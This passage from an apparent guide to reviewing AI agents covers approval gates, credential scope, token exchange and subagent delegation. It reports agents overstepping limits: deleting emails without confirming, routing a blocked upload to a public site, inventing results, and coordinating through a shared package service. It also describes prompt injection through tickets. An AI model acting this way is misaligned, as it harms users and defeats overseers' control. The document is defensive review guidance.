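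Published descriptions of agents rarely cover recovery. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and documents and found recovery clearly visible in only 2, compared with 40 for how the agent's tools are connected and controlled. They caution that their count covers only public information, so some systems may have recovery mechanisms that nobody has described. A reviewer should still ask to watch a restore, because a backup policy would have looked fine on paper at the Swedish production company too.

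### When only prevention is enough

Nagaraj and Lee turn the limits of rollback into a test that reviewers can apply before choosing any controls. They model an agent with three controls: review that detects and blocks harmful actions, reversibility, and prevention, which makes some or all of the catastrophic actions structurally impossible. Their Theorem 1.6 uses four quantities:

- θ is the smallest loss that a catastrophic, irreversible action can cause.
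- p is the probability of such an action in one episode, meaning one run of the agent, under the worst scenario considered.
- τ sets how far into the bad tail to look. At τ = 0.99, the model takes the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of episodes, which banks call expected shortfall.
- B is the largest average loss in that tail that the organisation will tolerate.

Without prevention, the average loss in the tail cannot fall below this floor:

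floor = θ × min(1, p ÷ (1 − τ))

If the floor is higher than B, no amount of review or rollback makes the agent acceptable. At best, review and rollback eliminate the recoverable losses and leave the irreversible ones. If irreversible losses occur in 0.59 per cent of episodes, they make up 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of episodes, and each is at least θ.

In the paper's example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.0059 and τ is 0.99, so the floor is about $29,700. The tolerance B is $2,500, about a twelfth of the floor. The simulated loss was $147,979, higher than the floor because most of the simulated catastrophes cost well over the $50,000 minimum.

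Nobody can measure a rate like 0.0059 for a new agent, but reviewers can instead solve the formula for the rate at which prevention becomes necessary. With the same θ, τ and B, that happens once a catastrophe is likelier than 1 in 2,000 episodes. Reviewers then only have to ask whether they could show that catastrophes are rarer than that, and for most new agents they couldn't. The answer depends on the chosen tail. Averaging over the worst 10 per cent of episodes instead would lower the floor to about $3,000, barely above the tolerance.

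The most important assumption is that review and rollback have no effect on the catastrophic action. Rollback has none by definition, because the action is irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that whether this holds for review depends on how a particular system is built. If review stops a share q of catastrophic actions, the floor falls to (1 − q) times its previous level. In their example, review would have to stop about 92 per cent of these actions to bring the floor down to $2,500, and about 98 per cent to bring the simulated loss down to the same amount.

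Nagaraj and Lee describe two preventive boundaries. The first is a permission that the agent cannot hold. The second is a separate route for the irreversible action, outside the agent and with its own authorisation. This route closely resembles an approval gate. It guarantees that the agent can't complete the action alone, but most of the risk remains if the person authorising the action approves nearly every request.

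### What an approval gate needs

An approval gate holds an action until someone or something other than the agent decides whether to allow it. The agent submits a request, and software outside the agent holds it, describes it to the approver, and carries out exactly that request if the approver agrees. The gate limits the agent's maximum completed effect only if the decision comes before the effect. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message is too late.

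The approver needs to know what will change. OpenAI says reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. Many current prompts show the command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. This seems especially useful because it helps people see which prompts deserve their attention.

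If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not happen. In Fokou's design, the system sends the request to every channel the user has connected, and the first response decides it. If none arrives within 300 seconds, the system refuses the request. An error in the validation software also blocks the action. Five minutes may suit someone at a computer, but a shop would probably want to keep the request in a queue overnight, still unapproved. Fokou's design also limits how many requests the system can send, because an attacker could flood the user with harmless ones until the user approves requests by reflex.

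A person who approves an agent's action within seconds may not have considered it carefully. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) report in *SENTINEL-RL* that their security agent takes a median of 6.3 seconds to detect a threat, investigate it, recommend a response and obtain human approval. The person therefore has only a few seconds to decide on an action that could cut a working machine off from the network.

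The gate must also be outside the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it started deleting her emails anyway. If the agent decides when to ask, it may not ask when it is mistaken or manipulated. The agent also should not write the description that the approver relies on, because it could describe a payment to a stranger as a routine refund. The software can take the recipient and amount from the request itself. Approval has to arrive through a channel that neither customers nor the agent can write to, because a customer could falsely claim in a ticket that a supervisor has approved something.

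Refusing one request may not be enough, because an agent can look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. An approval gate should therefore cover every way an agent could cause a given effect.

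### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported early in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. Its engineers attribute the high rate to approval fatigue, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful person would also approve.

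A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made people worse at catching the command, but about five in six approved it even when fresh.

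Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. That is below the 92 per cent that Nagaraj and Lee's invented example would require. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so having a person check whatever it let through might not have added much.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this study. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and people guarding their own production database might be more careful. Anthropic's data from real use give weaker support for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode,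 so different kinds of work could explain some of the gap.

Yan studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules reduced the average number of approval prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions went through, compared with about 40 per cent when people reviewed each action.

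The rules were less effective than they might have been because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then usually approved the requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Yan's groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show that fewer prompts made people less careful, but it is evidence against the hope that fewer prompts will make them careful.

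### Few gates or many

One argument for using only a few approval gates, placed according to consequences, is that people may disable all of them if there are too many. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports, and explains that without it a session can involve hundreds of prompts.

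People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This comparison somewhat overstates how closely users check plans for danger, since they may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams. Shi and DiFranzo similarly recommend directing human attention to changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the user.

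The case for more gates is that someone has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and may get it wrong. In Yan's study, 5 of the 18 actions fit none of the four categories and ran without a prompt. Small actions can also add up. If refunds over $500 need approval, an attacker who knows this can request several smaller ones. Ordinary prompts also work occasionally. At PocketOS, a warning that the agent was about to delete a production volume might well have caught someone's attention.

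These are good reasons to classify actions carefully, but they don't justify asking a person to approve every one, because people rarely refuse. An enforced cap handles the accumulated small refunds better than a person reviewing each one. The software can ask by default about actions that nobody has classified, as Yan's prototype does. OpenAI wants each consequential boundary to have an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path, so that the approver isn't the only protection. Anthropic is making auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

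Organisations should also be wary of treating past approvals as evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a harness that stops requesting approval after ten approvals may be relying on decisions the user made only because they were busy.

### The refund agent's emails

The shop limits refunds, and with the daily cap it can probably tolerate a wrong one. It has no comparable limits on emails. The review's third finding is that the refund agent sends emails without any gate, although the shop can't recall them and a single message could disclose a record or make a promise.

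Requiring a person to approve every email would recreate the problem with permission prompts. Most emails only confirm a refund, so ordinary software can fill in a fixed template with the amount and order number from the payment service's records and send it without approval. Any email the agent writes itself needs approval from a member of staff, who sees the recipient, the full text, the ticket and the order. If nobody responds by the end of the working day, the email stays unsent and the ticket goes to a person.

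To close the finding, a tester has the agent write an email promising a replacement and confirms that the email is not sent until someone approves it. The tester also checks that the email service does not send an email if its approval request has expired or its text was changed after approval.

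## Credential scope: what the agent's keys and tokens permit

The approval gate on the refund agent's emails works only if the agent has no other way to send email. If its token lets it send messages directly through the email service, a manipulated agent could bypass the gate. Reviewers therefore check the scope of each credential: the resources and operations it covers, the services that accept it, and how long it stays valid.

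### Who is acting, and for which task

When an agent sends a request, reviewers need to distinguish four things. Identity is who or what is acting. Authentication is the proof of that identity, usually a token. Authorisation is what the service allows that identity to do. Task authority is what the current job requires, which is usually much less than the service allows.

OpenAI writes, "A runtime credential is not task authority". For example, the refund agent might be working on one customer's ticket and send $200 to a different customer. The payment service accepts the request because the token is genuine and the amount is below $500. It has no information about tickets, so it can't detect that the job didn't call for that payment.

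OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity. If the refund agent used the shop manager's account, it could do everything the manager can, and services couldn't set stricter limits for the agent than for the manager. OpenAI also wants the identity to include the current task. If the token identifies only "the refund agent", a service can't check whether a payment belongs to the ticket the agent is working on.

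### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

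Least privilege matters more for agents than for most software. A conventional refund program with permission to delete customer accounts won't delete any unless a programmer has written code to do so, so the extra permission may do no harm for years. An agent chooses its own actions and may decide that deleting an account would solve the problem it is working on.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default and listing what is allowed, rather than listing what is forbidden. Both lists will contain mistakes, but people soon notice when a necessary operation is missing from the allowed list, because the agent fails at its job. If a dangerous operation is missing from the forbidden list, everything appears to work. They add that their principles are warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation calls for a closer look and may turn out to be unimportant.

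### The confused deputy

An agent with only the permissions it needs can still use them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler did this in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Users could choose a file for the compiler to store debugging information in. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had allowed it to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When a user entered the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging information.

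Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved this, because the billing file wasn't the only sensitive file in the directory and some users might have had good reason to write there.

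Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own capability only to write the statistics. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

Agents are in much the same position as the compiler. A customer who can't issue a refund can write a ticket to an agent that can. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, where the intruder sends the agent carefully worded requests and the agent carries them out with privileges that an ordinary user doesn't have. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only when the agent was first deployed, and other agents had since come to trust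 whatever it produced.

Least privilege doesn't fully solve this, because a procurement agent has to be able to approve payments. The service also needs to identify whose request the agent is carrying out. For the refund agent, a token that covers only the order in the current ticket would provide much of the protection of Hardy's capability. A customer could still argue for an undeserved refund, but couldn't get the agent to refund someone else's order.

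Hardy worked for a company that sold a capability-based system, so he had a reason to promote capabilities. But he also warned that some systems had added capabilities to older mechanisms and ended up with the disadvantages of both. The same could easily happen with agents. If a team introduces narrow tokens but leaves the old broad key where the agent can read it, the agent can still do everything that key allows.

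### How a credential can be too broad

Reviewers can check seven dimensions of a credential:

| Dimension | What the reviewer asks | Example of excessive breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Which records, files or accounts does it cover? | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Operations | What can its holder do with them? | A key for managing web domains can delete storage |
| Environment | Does it work on test systems, live systems or both? | A key for the test database opens the live one |
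| Recipient service | Which services accept it? | A token for the email service also works at the payment service |
| Lifetime | When does it expire? | A key works until somebody remembers to cancel it |
| Holders | Who else has a copy? | Several agents share one key |
| Further credentials | Can its holder create or obtain others? | An agent can edit the policy that sets its own permissions |

The Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share, and then act as a trusted agent. If a vendor's platform stores the credentials, the vendor holds them too. Under OpenAI's division of responsibilities, the platform must protect the credentials, and the customer must limit the access those credentials give and check that the limits work.

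An agent that can obtain further credentials can get around all the other limits. A token that expires in 10 minutes offers little protection if the agent can use it to create a permanent key. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists ways an agent with no permission to delete a backup might still delete it. The agent might take on a backup administrator's role, edit an access policy, retrieve an administrator's stored token, or ask a helper service with unrestricted access to delete the backup.

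Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that finding out whether a user of a shared computer could open a file requires asking whether that user could change the file's permissions, then whether the user could change who may change them, and so on. Reviewers should likewise treat an agent's credential as being as broad as the most powerful credential it can be used to obtain.

Backups need stricter separation than most resources. Jarmak argues that no credential available to an agent should let it delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten their retention period. The retention period is easy to overlook, but changing it from 30 days to one could destroy 29 days of backups without a delete request. If the agent needs to know when the last backup succeeded, it can check a read-only monitoring page.

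### Exchanging a task token for a narrower one

One way to keep credentials narrow is to create them for each task. OpenAI describes the general design, and Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify a protocol for the central step. OAuth is a widely used family of standards for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. For the refund agent, the process could work like this:

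1. A ticket arrives, and the shop's software creates a task. It issues a task token that identifies the agent, the permitted purpose and the principal, meaning the person, organisation or system on whose authority the agent acts.
2. When the agent wants to issue a refund, the harness sends the task token to an authorisation server, a program that issues other tokens. The request names the payment service as the recipient and refunds as the operation.
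3. The authorisation server checks the request against the shop's rules. It can refuse, or it can grant less than the harness asked for, in which case it has to state what it granted.
4. The harness receives a short-lived token for the payment service and attaches it to the refund request. The token in the protocol's worked example lasts one minute.
5. The payment service checks the token on every call, including whether it covers this operation and this order.
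6. The token expires. The next task starts with a new task token.

The harness handles the tokens, so the model doesn't need to see them. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's context window (the text the model is working with), which makes it harder for an injected instruction to get the model to reveal them. This protection is weaker if the agent has a shell and can open the files where the harness stores its tokens.

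In the OAuth token exchange protocol, Jones and colleagues let each service define its own scopes, so a token can be limited to one order only if the payment service offers such a scope. They also leave the tokens' security properties outside the specification. Reviewers therefore learn very little about an agent's access from knowing that it uses token exchange.

A single token request can also produce more access than anybody intended. If it lists several operations and several services, it covers every operation at every service. Suppose the refund agent needs to read orders and write refunds. If one token lets it read and write at both the order service and the payment service, it has four rights when it needs two, and it could alter orders. Two tokens, one for reading orders and one for writing refunds, would avoid this.

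A token normally remains valid after it is exchanged for another. A thief who copies a task token could try to exchange it for others, so Jones and colleagues advise that the authorisation server check the requester's identity as well as the token. The worst arrangement is probably for the agent to keep a broad, permanent key and exchange it for narrow tokens.

A short token lifetime helps mainly against theft. Someone who stole a one-minute token for the refund agent could still make 10 refunds of $500 before it expired. A manipulated agent could do more damage because it could request a new token every minute. The authorisation server has to compare each request with the task and stop issuing refund tokens for an order once the shop has refunded it.

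The exchanged token can support either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the token identifies only the principal, so the service can't distinguish the agent's requests from the principal's. A delegation token identifies both, which is usually better because the service can then set tighter limits on the agent than on the person it represents.

### Stale authorisation

Services sometimes check a permission once and store the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. In their support-ticket scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access when the system starts. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent continues to rely on the stored decisions, so it can use sensitive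 account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access. They were sceptical of storing the results of these checks to save time, because the system must then update every stored result when someone's authority changes.

Checking every call against a central list can be slow, so many systems check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. A withdrawn permission can then keep working until the token expires. If the shop withdraws a permission at noon, a one-minute token stops working by 12:01, but an eight-hour token issued just before noon works until almost 8 p.m. To test for this, a reviewer can have the agent use a harmless permission, withdraw that permission, and have the agent try it again without restarting.

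### The state of the standards

Standards for agent identity are still in draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices built on OAuth and on WIMSE, an existing architecture for identifying running programs. It doesn't define a new protocol. By September 9, the WIMSE working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, had adopted the document and replaced it with a draft of its own, so OpenAI's August guide is out of date in describing it as an individual draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the proposal, which could still change considerably.

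The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published an analysis of responses to a request for information on agent security. OpenAI cites both and says many of the frameworks and protocols in this area are still being extended to suit agents.

Reviewers don't need to wait for this work to finish. Token exchange has been a proposed internet standard since January 2020, and anyone with access to a running system can test whether a service refuses a request.

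### Auditing the running process

Jarmak's procedure starts with one deployed agent and examines the authority of its running process rather than the authority shown in an architecture diagram. The reviewer lists every destructive action the process could take without a new human decision, including actions it could take through other services, by obtaining new credentials or by changing access policies. For each action, the reviewer records the identity it would use, what it could affect, and the evidence that the system permits or denies it.

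To make the list, the reviewer has to search the files, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) and password stores that the agent's account can read. At PocketOS, this search would have found the Railway token in the unrelated file. The reviewer then works out what each credential permits.

Next, Jarmak tests whether the limits block prohibited operations and allow permitted ones. The agent's ordinary identity attempts a prohibited write, which the system enforcing the limit must deny. A separate identity with temporary extra permission then attempts the one operation it was created for, which must succeed. That identity also attempts similar destructive operations, which the system must deny. Without the test of the permitted operation, a reviewer might approve a configuration that blocks everything, including the recovery work it was supposed to allow.

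The tester should send these requests directly with the agent's credentials rather than ask the agent to make them, because the agent's refusal is not an enforced limit. The tester should also read the error message. "Record not found" doesn't prove the token lacked permission, because the service might have deleted the record if it had existed. The safest test is to create a disposable record and try to delete it.

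In a benchmark of her own, Jarmak used file ownership instead of a prompt instruction to protect files. The files belonged to a different user account, so the operating system refused any attempt by the agent to change them. Each trial tested both a permitted and a prohibited action. She cautions that a successful test applies only to the configuration tested, and recommends repeating it after any change to a role, scope, tool or way of passing on authority.

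There is little direct evidence of how much harm such audits prevent. Jarmak's review covers 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, but its evidence on containment consists of incident reports and accounts from individual organisations, with no controlled comparison of the practices she recommends. She argues that this gap shouldn't delay action where a production system is exposed. When she ranked 52 practices by consequence, rank had almost no correlation (−0.004) with whether a practice had strong evidence behind it.

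Research on how often agents have excessive permissions is also sparse. The closest large measurement that Jarmak reports is of agents' behaviour, from a benchmark called AgentS4D. It ran 20 combinations of model and harness on 328 tasks that its designers had seeded with risks, and 68 per cent of the 6,560 runs showed signs of unsafe behaviour. These figures don't measure how many agents in ordinary use have too much access, or how often those agents misbehave.

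AgentS4D shows why access problems can go unnoticed. In 66.22 per cent of all runs, the agent behaved unsafely but still completed its task. These runs made up about 97 per cent of the unsafe runs, so an owner who checked only whether the task was done would have missed nearly all the unsafe runs.

### When nobody can predict the task

It is hard to limit an agent's credentials in advance when nobody knows what it will need, and people often use an agent because they don't know how to solve a problem. An agent investigating a failed software release might need the logs, the configuration or the deployment history, and nobody can say which until it has started.

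Some evidence supports this objection. Jarmak cites a practitioner's account of a year of agent deployments inside one organisation, in which very narrow permissions left agents making decisions from incomplete information. The same account says broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

Jarmak proposes deciding on read and write access separately. The agent investigating the release can read the logs, the configuration and the running version, but not change them. If it concludes that the previous version should be restored, it names the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate program then authorises that one change with a token that expires after the call. OpenAI similarly recommends pausing when a legitimate task goes beyond its original scope, and prefers a time-limited grant to a permanent increase in access.

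This seems convincing for write access, because an organisation can usually list its most destructive operations even if it can't predict every task. Read access is harder, since an agent that can read everything can also disclose everything. Jarmak recommends considering how sensitive the data is, so the release agent might see every log but no customer records. Some tasks will need sensitive data that nobody anticipated, and then the agent has to stop and ask.

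Some services don't offer narrow enough permissions. Jarmak cites an engineer who asked how to separate destructive requests from legitimate ones sent through the same interface, and found no satisfactory answer except having a person approve each call. She suggests putting a small service in front of the platform to accept only specific kinds of request, or running the agent where nothing valuable can be lost. If neither is possible, a person has to approve the destructive actions.

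Adding more detailed rules creates its own problems. At Tymshare, the rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke working programs. A reviewer who finds a policy this complicated should probably ask for fewer operations rather than another exception.

### Friction and workarounds

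Narrow tokens can also make people less careful. A developer whose agent keeps being denied access may give it a personal key, which is likely to be broader than the token it replaces and unknown to the security team. This is a form of the shadow adoption that Clinton describes. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles, alongside least privilege.

Token exchange avoids some of this friction because programs request and issue the tokens. Setting it up is extra work for engineers, but the person using the agent may never notice the exchange. A small company might reasonably find that setup too expensive for one agent, and could start with a separate key for each service, each limited to the operations the agent needs.

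Jarmak recommends grouping permissions around decisions that people recognise. One approved deployment plan could authorise a fixed series of steps for one service and one version, instead of requiring a request at every step. Deletion and changes to credentials or access policy would still need separate approval because they are the most dangerous operations.

The objection is a good reason to make access easier to request, but not to give every agent a broad key in advance. Reviewers can check how often the agent's requests fail and how long people wait for an exception. They should also look for personal keys when they audit the running process, since finding one suggests the official route is too slow.

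### The refund agent's token

When the reviewer tests the refund agent's token, the payment service accepts refund requests, as expected. It also accepts requests to change the shop's payout account, the bank account where the service deposits customers' payments.

The limits on refunds don't stop an attacker from redirecting the shop's income with a single request. The losses would continue until somebody noticed that the money had stopped arriving. Anyone who obtained the token could send that request directly, even though the agent's instructions don't mention payout accounts and the harness may offer no tool for changing them.

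The review's fourth finding is that the refund agent's token can change the payout account. The shop replaces that token with one that can only issue refunds and read the related payments. If the payment service doesn't offer such a token, the shop can put a small program between the agent and the service. The program keeps the broader token where the agent can't read it and passes on only refund requests. Staff who need to change the payout account use a separate credential.

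To close the finding, a tester uses the agent's new credential to try to change the shop's payout account. The tester enters the account the shop already uses, so nothing changes if the request succeeds. The request must fail for lack of permission. The tester then confirms that the agent can still refund a test order, that the payment service rejects the old token, and that no other credential within the agent's reach can change the payout account.

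## Subagents and the authority they inherit

When many tickets arrive at once, the refund agent can start up to four subagents, and each needs some access to the shop's systems. Replacing the refund agent's token achieves little if a subagent can still change the payout account or email customers without approval. Reviewers therefore check what authority an agent passes to every agent it can start.

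### Delegation, tool calls and outside agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegating a task from dividing it into parts. Whoever delegates a task also assigns authority and responsibility for it, so someone has to be accountable for the result.

In a tool call, such as the refund agent looking up an order, a program performs one defined operation and returns the answer. A subagent runs a model that has its own instructions and tools and chooses its own steps. The difference is easy to miss in a tool inventory, because a harness may offer "start a subagent" as one more tool. OpenAI's models, for example, start subagents through a collaboration tool.

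The shop controls how its subagents run, so reviewers can demand more of them than of an agent that another organisation runs. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent for lost-parcel claims whether a parcel arrived. The shop can't set that agent's instructions or inspect its credentials, and the courier may prefer an answer that avoids a payout. Reviewers should treat the agent's replies as low-trust input and limit what the refund agent can disclose to it.

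### Passing on less authority

Attenuation means narrowing authority as one agent passes it to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines it as letting the delegate act only on a subset of the actions or resources permitted to the delegator. A good rule for subagents is stricter, giving each one only the part of its parent's authority that its subtask needs, and only until the subtask ends.

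*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a summarising subtask, which should not inherit permission to write. The paper describes narrowing authority at each step as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. That description may be too cautious, since the rule applies the old principle of least privilege to one agent starting another.

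Copying the parent's token breaks the rule. Suppose the refund agent uses a subagent to summarise a customer's old tickets and gives it a copy of its own token. The subagent only needs to read tickets, but it can now issue refunds, so an instruction hidden in an old ticket could lead it to make a payment. The copy also keeps working after the subagent finishes the summary. The payment service can't distinguish the subagent from its parent, and the shop can't withdraw the subagent's access without cutting off the refund agent too.

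The purpose of the work can also be lost when agents delegate it, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls the transitive delegation problem. An agent summarises the user's request and gives part of it to a subagent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The request looks genuine to the service, but nothing connects it to what the user authorised.

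Token exchange can give each subagent a narrower token. Some designs also use cryptography to stop anyone from widening a token's scope when passing it on. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the choice of scope may still depend on a model. The cryptography prevents a subagent from getting more permissions than its parent has, but the subagent can still get more than it needs. A manipulated refund agent could give its full refund permission to a subagent that writes summaries, and the resulting token would be valid. It is safer for the harness to choose the permissions from a fixed list of subtask types.

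Software also needs a way to decide whether one scope is narrower than another. This is easy when a parent that can refund up to $500 passes on permission to refund up to $100. It is harder when the parent can refund any order up to $100 and a subagent requests permission to refund one particular order up to $500. The request covers fewer orders but exceeds the parent's $100 limit, so the parent shouldn't be able to grant it. *Overlaying Governance* finds no ordering of scopes that works across all domains, so the shop has to write its own rules for refunds.

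A subagent's authority should end with its subtask, but this is harder to arrange when the subagent serves several parents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that can withdraw one grant while a shared agent keeps its access through another. This avoids interrupting legitimate work, but someone who withdraws a grant because of an attack needs to check that the agent doesn't have another grant for the same access.

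### Limits on number and depth

Reviewers ask for six facts about an agent's subagents, and for the software that enforces each limit:

| Question | An acceptable answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Who may start subagents? | Only the refund agent |
| How many? | Four at a time, with a ceiling on the number started each hour |
| How deep can the chain go? | One level, so subagents cannot start others |
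| Which tools do they get? | Reading the assigned ticket and its order |
| Whose budget do they use? | The refund agent's, so that they share one allowance |
| What does the system record? | The parent, subtask, permissions and expiry of every grant |

The number of subagents each agent can start and the depth of the chain both matter because the total grows quickly. If every agent can start five subagents and the chain can go three levels deep, the first agent can end up with 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents below it. A fourth level would add 625 more. A reviewer who saw only the limit of five might reasonably expect a handful. A cap on the total for each task is easier to check because it holds however the agents divide the work.

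Subagents can also raise the bound on the loss. The earlier figure of $175,000 in 35 minutes assumed a single token. If the refund agent and its four subagents each have a token with the same permissions, and the payment service applies its rate limit to each token, the bound rises to 5 × $175,000 = $875,000. With 155 subagents, it would be $27.3 million.

Five copies of a single token would share one allowance of 10 refunds a minute. Separate tokens are better for most purposes, but each one raises the total allowed when limits apply per token. The $6,000 daily cap applies to the shop's account, so it stays the same whether one agent is making refunds or 156.

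Even the $875,000 figure assumes that each subagent keeps the same token for the full 35 minutes. If the refund agent can end a subagent and start another, the replacement may get a new allowance. The agent could repeat this many times a minute without running more than four subagents at once, which is why the table includes an hourly ceiling.

Subagents can also cause problems without making payments. OpenAI's guide for enterprises tells reviewers to test for runaway or cascading execution, where repeated actions disrupt services, run up costs or spread errors. They should confirm that delegation has enforceable limits. A shared budget also helps, because an agent that keeps delegating work will eventually exhaust it.

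### Separated roles and recorded grants

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating duties between agents by defining roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They don't define these roles, but presumably the orchestrator assigns work, the reader gathers information, and the actuator carries out actions. They also recommend setting clear boundaries between the roles and making delegations expire.

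In the shop, a reader agent could take the order number, reason and requested amount from a customer's ticket and pass them to an actuator agent that never sees the ticket. Any instruction the customer planted in the ticket would then reach only the reader, which can't pay anyone, unless the reader passed it on. A free-text summary could include the instruction, but a few fixed fields leave very little room for it. The customer could still give a false reason for the refund, so the payment service must still enforce the return period.

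The agencies also want to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The literal wording could mean that a timer and a record make approval unnecessary. A reviewer should probably require approval, a timer and a record. A grant chain records who gave which authority to whom, from the principal to the subagent that acted. The shop would also need that record to find every subagent when it stops the parent.

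The agencies recommend keeping a registry of every authorised agent. Services refuse access to any agent that isn't listed, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. The agencies warn that agents may start subagents in ways that operators can't always see. A reviewer can test this by having the refund agent start a subagent and checking whether it appears in the registry and on the operator's screen.

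### Trust between agents

Attenuation limits what a subagent can do, but it doesn't protect the parent from what the subagent returns. Suppose a subagent with read-only access summarises a web page that contains a hidden instruction. If the summary includes the instruction, the parent may follow it using its own, wider permissions.

Tomašev and colleagues explain why agents might not question such instructions. They borrow a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that a person carries out without thinking much about them. In current models, they argue, this range includes any request that doesn't trigger a hard safety violation. If agent A passes a slightly wrong request to agent B, and B passes it to C, all three may miss the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a person.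 This would help, but it depends on the model's judgement, so it is not an enforced limit.

Errors can spread without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a small coordination flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then fail and invent results, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The instructions reach other agents because the agents trust each other's messages. The scenario is hypothetical and the agencies do not estimate its likelihood, but each step is plausible.

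They recommend authenticating calls between agents and checking that nobody has altered or replayed a message. These checks stop an outsider from forging a message, but a manipulated agent's genuine messages would still pass them. A message from another agent should therefore never count as approval for a consequential action.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can start taking instructions from each other even when nobody has connected them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

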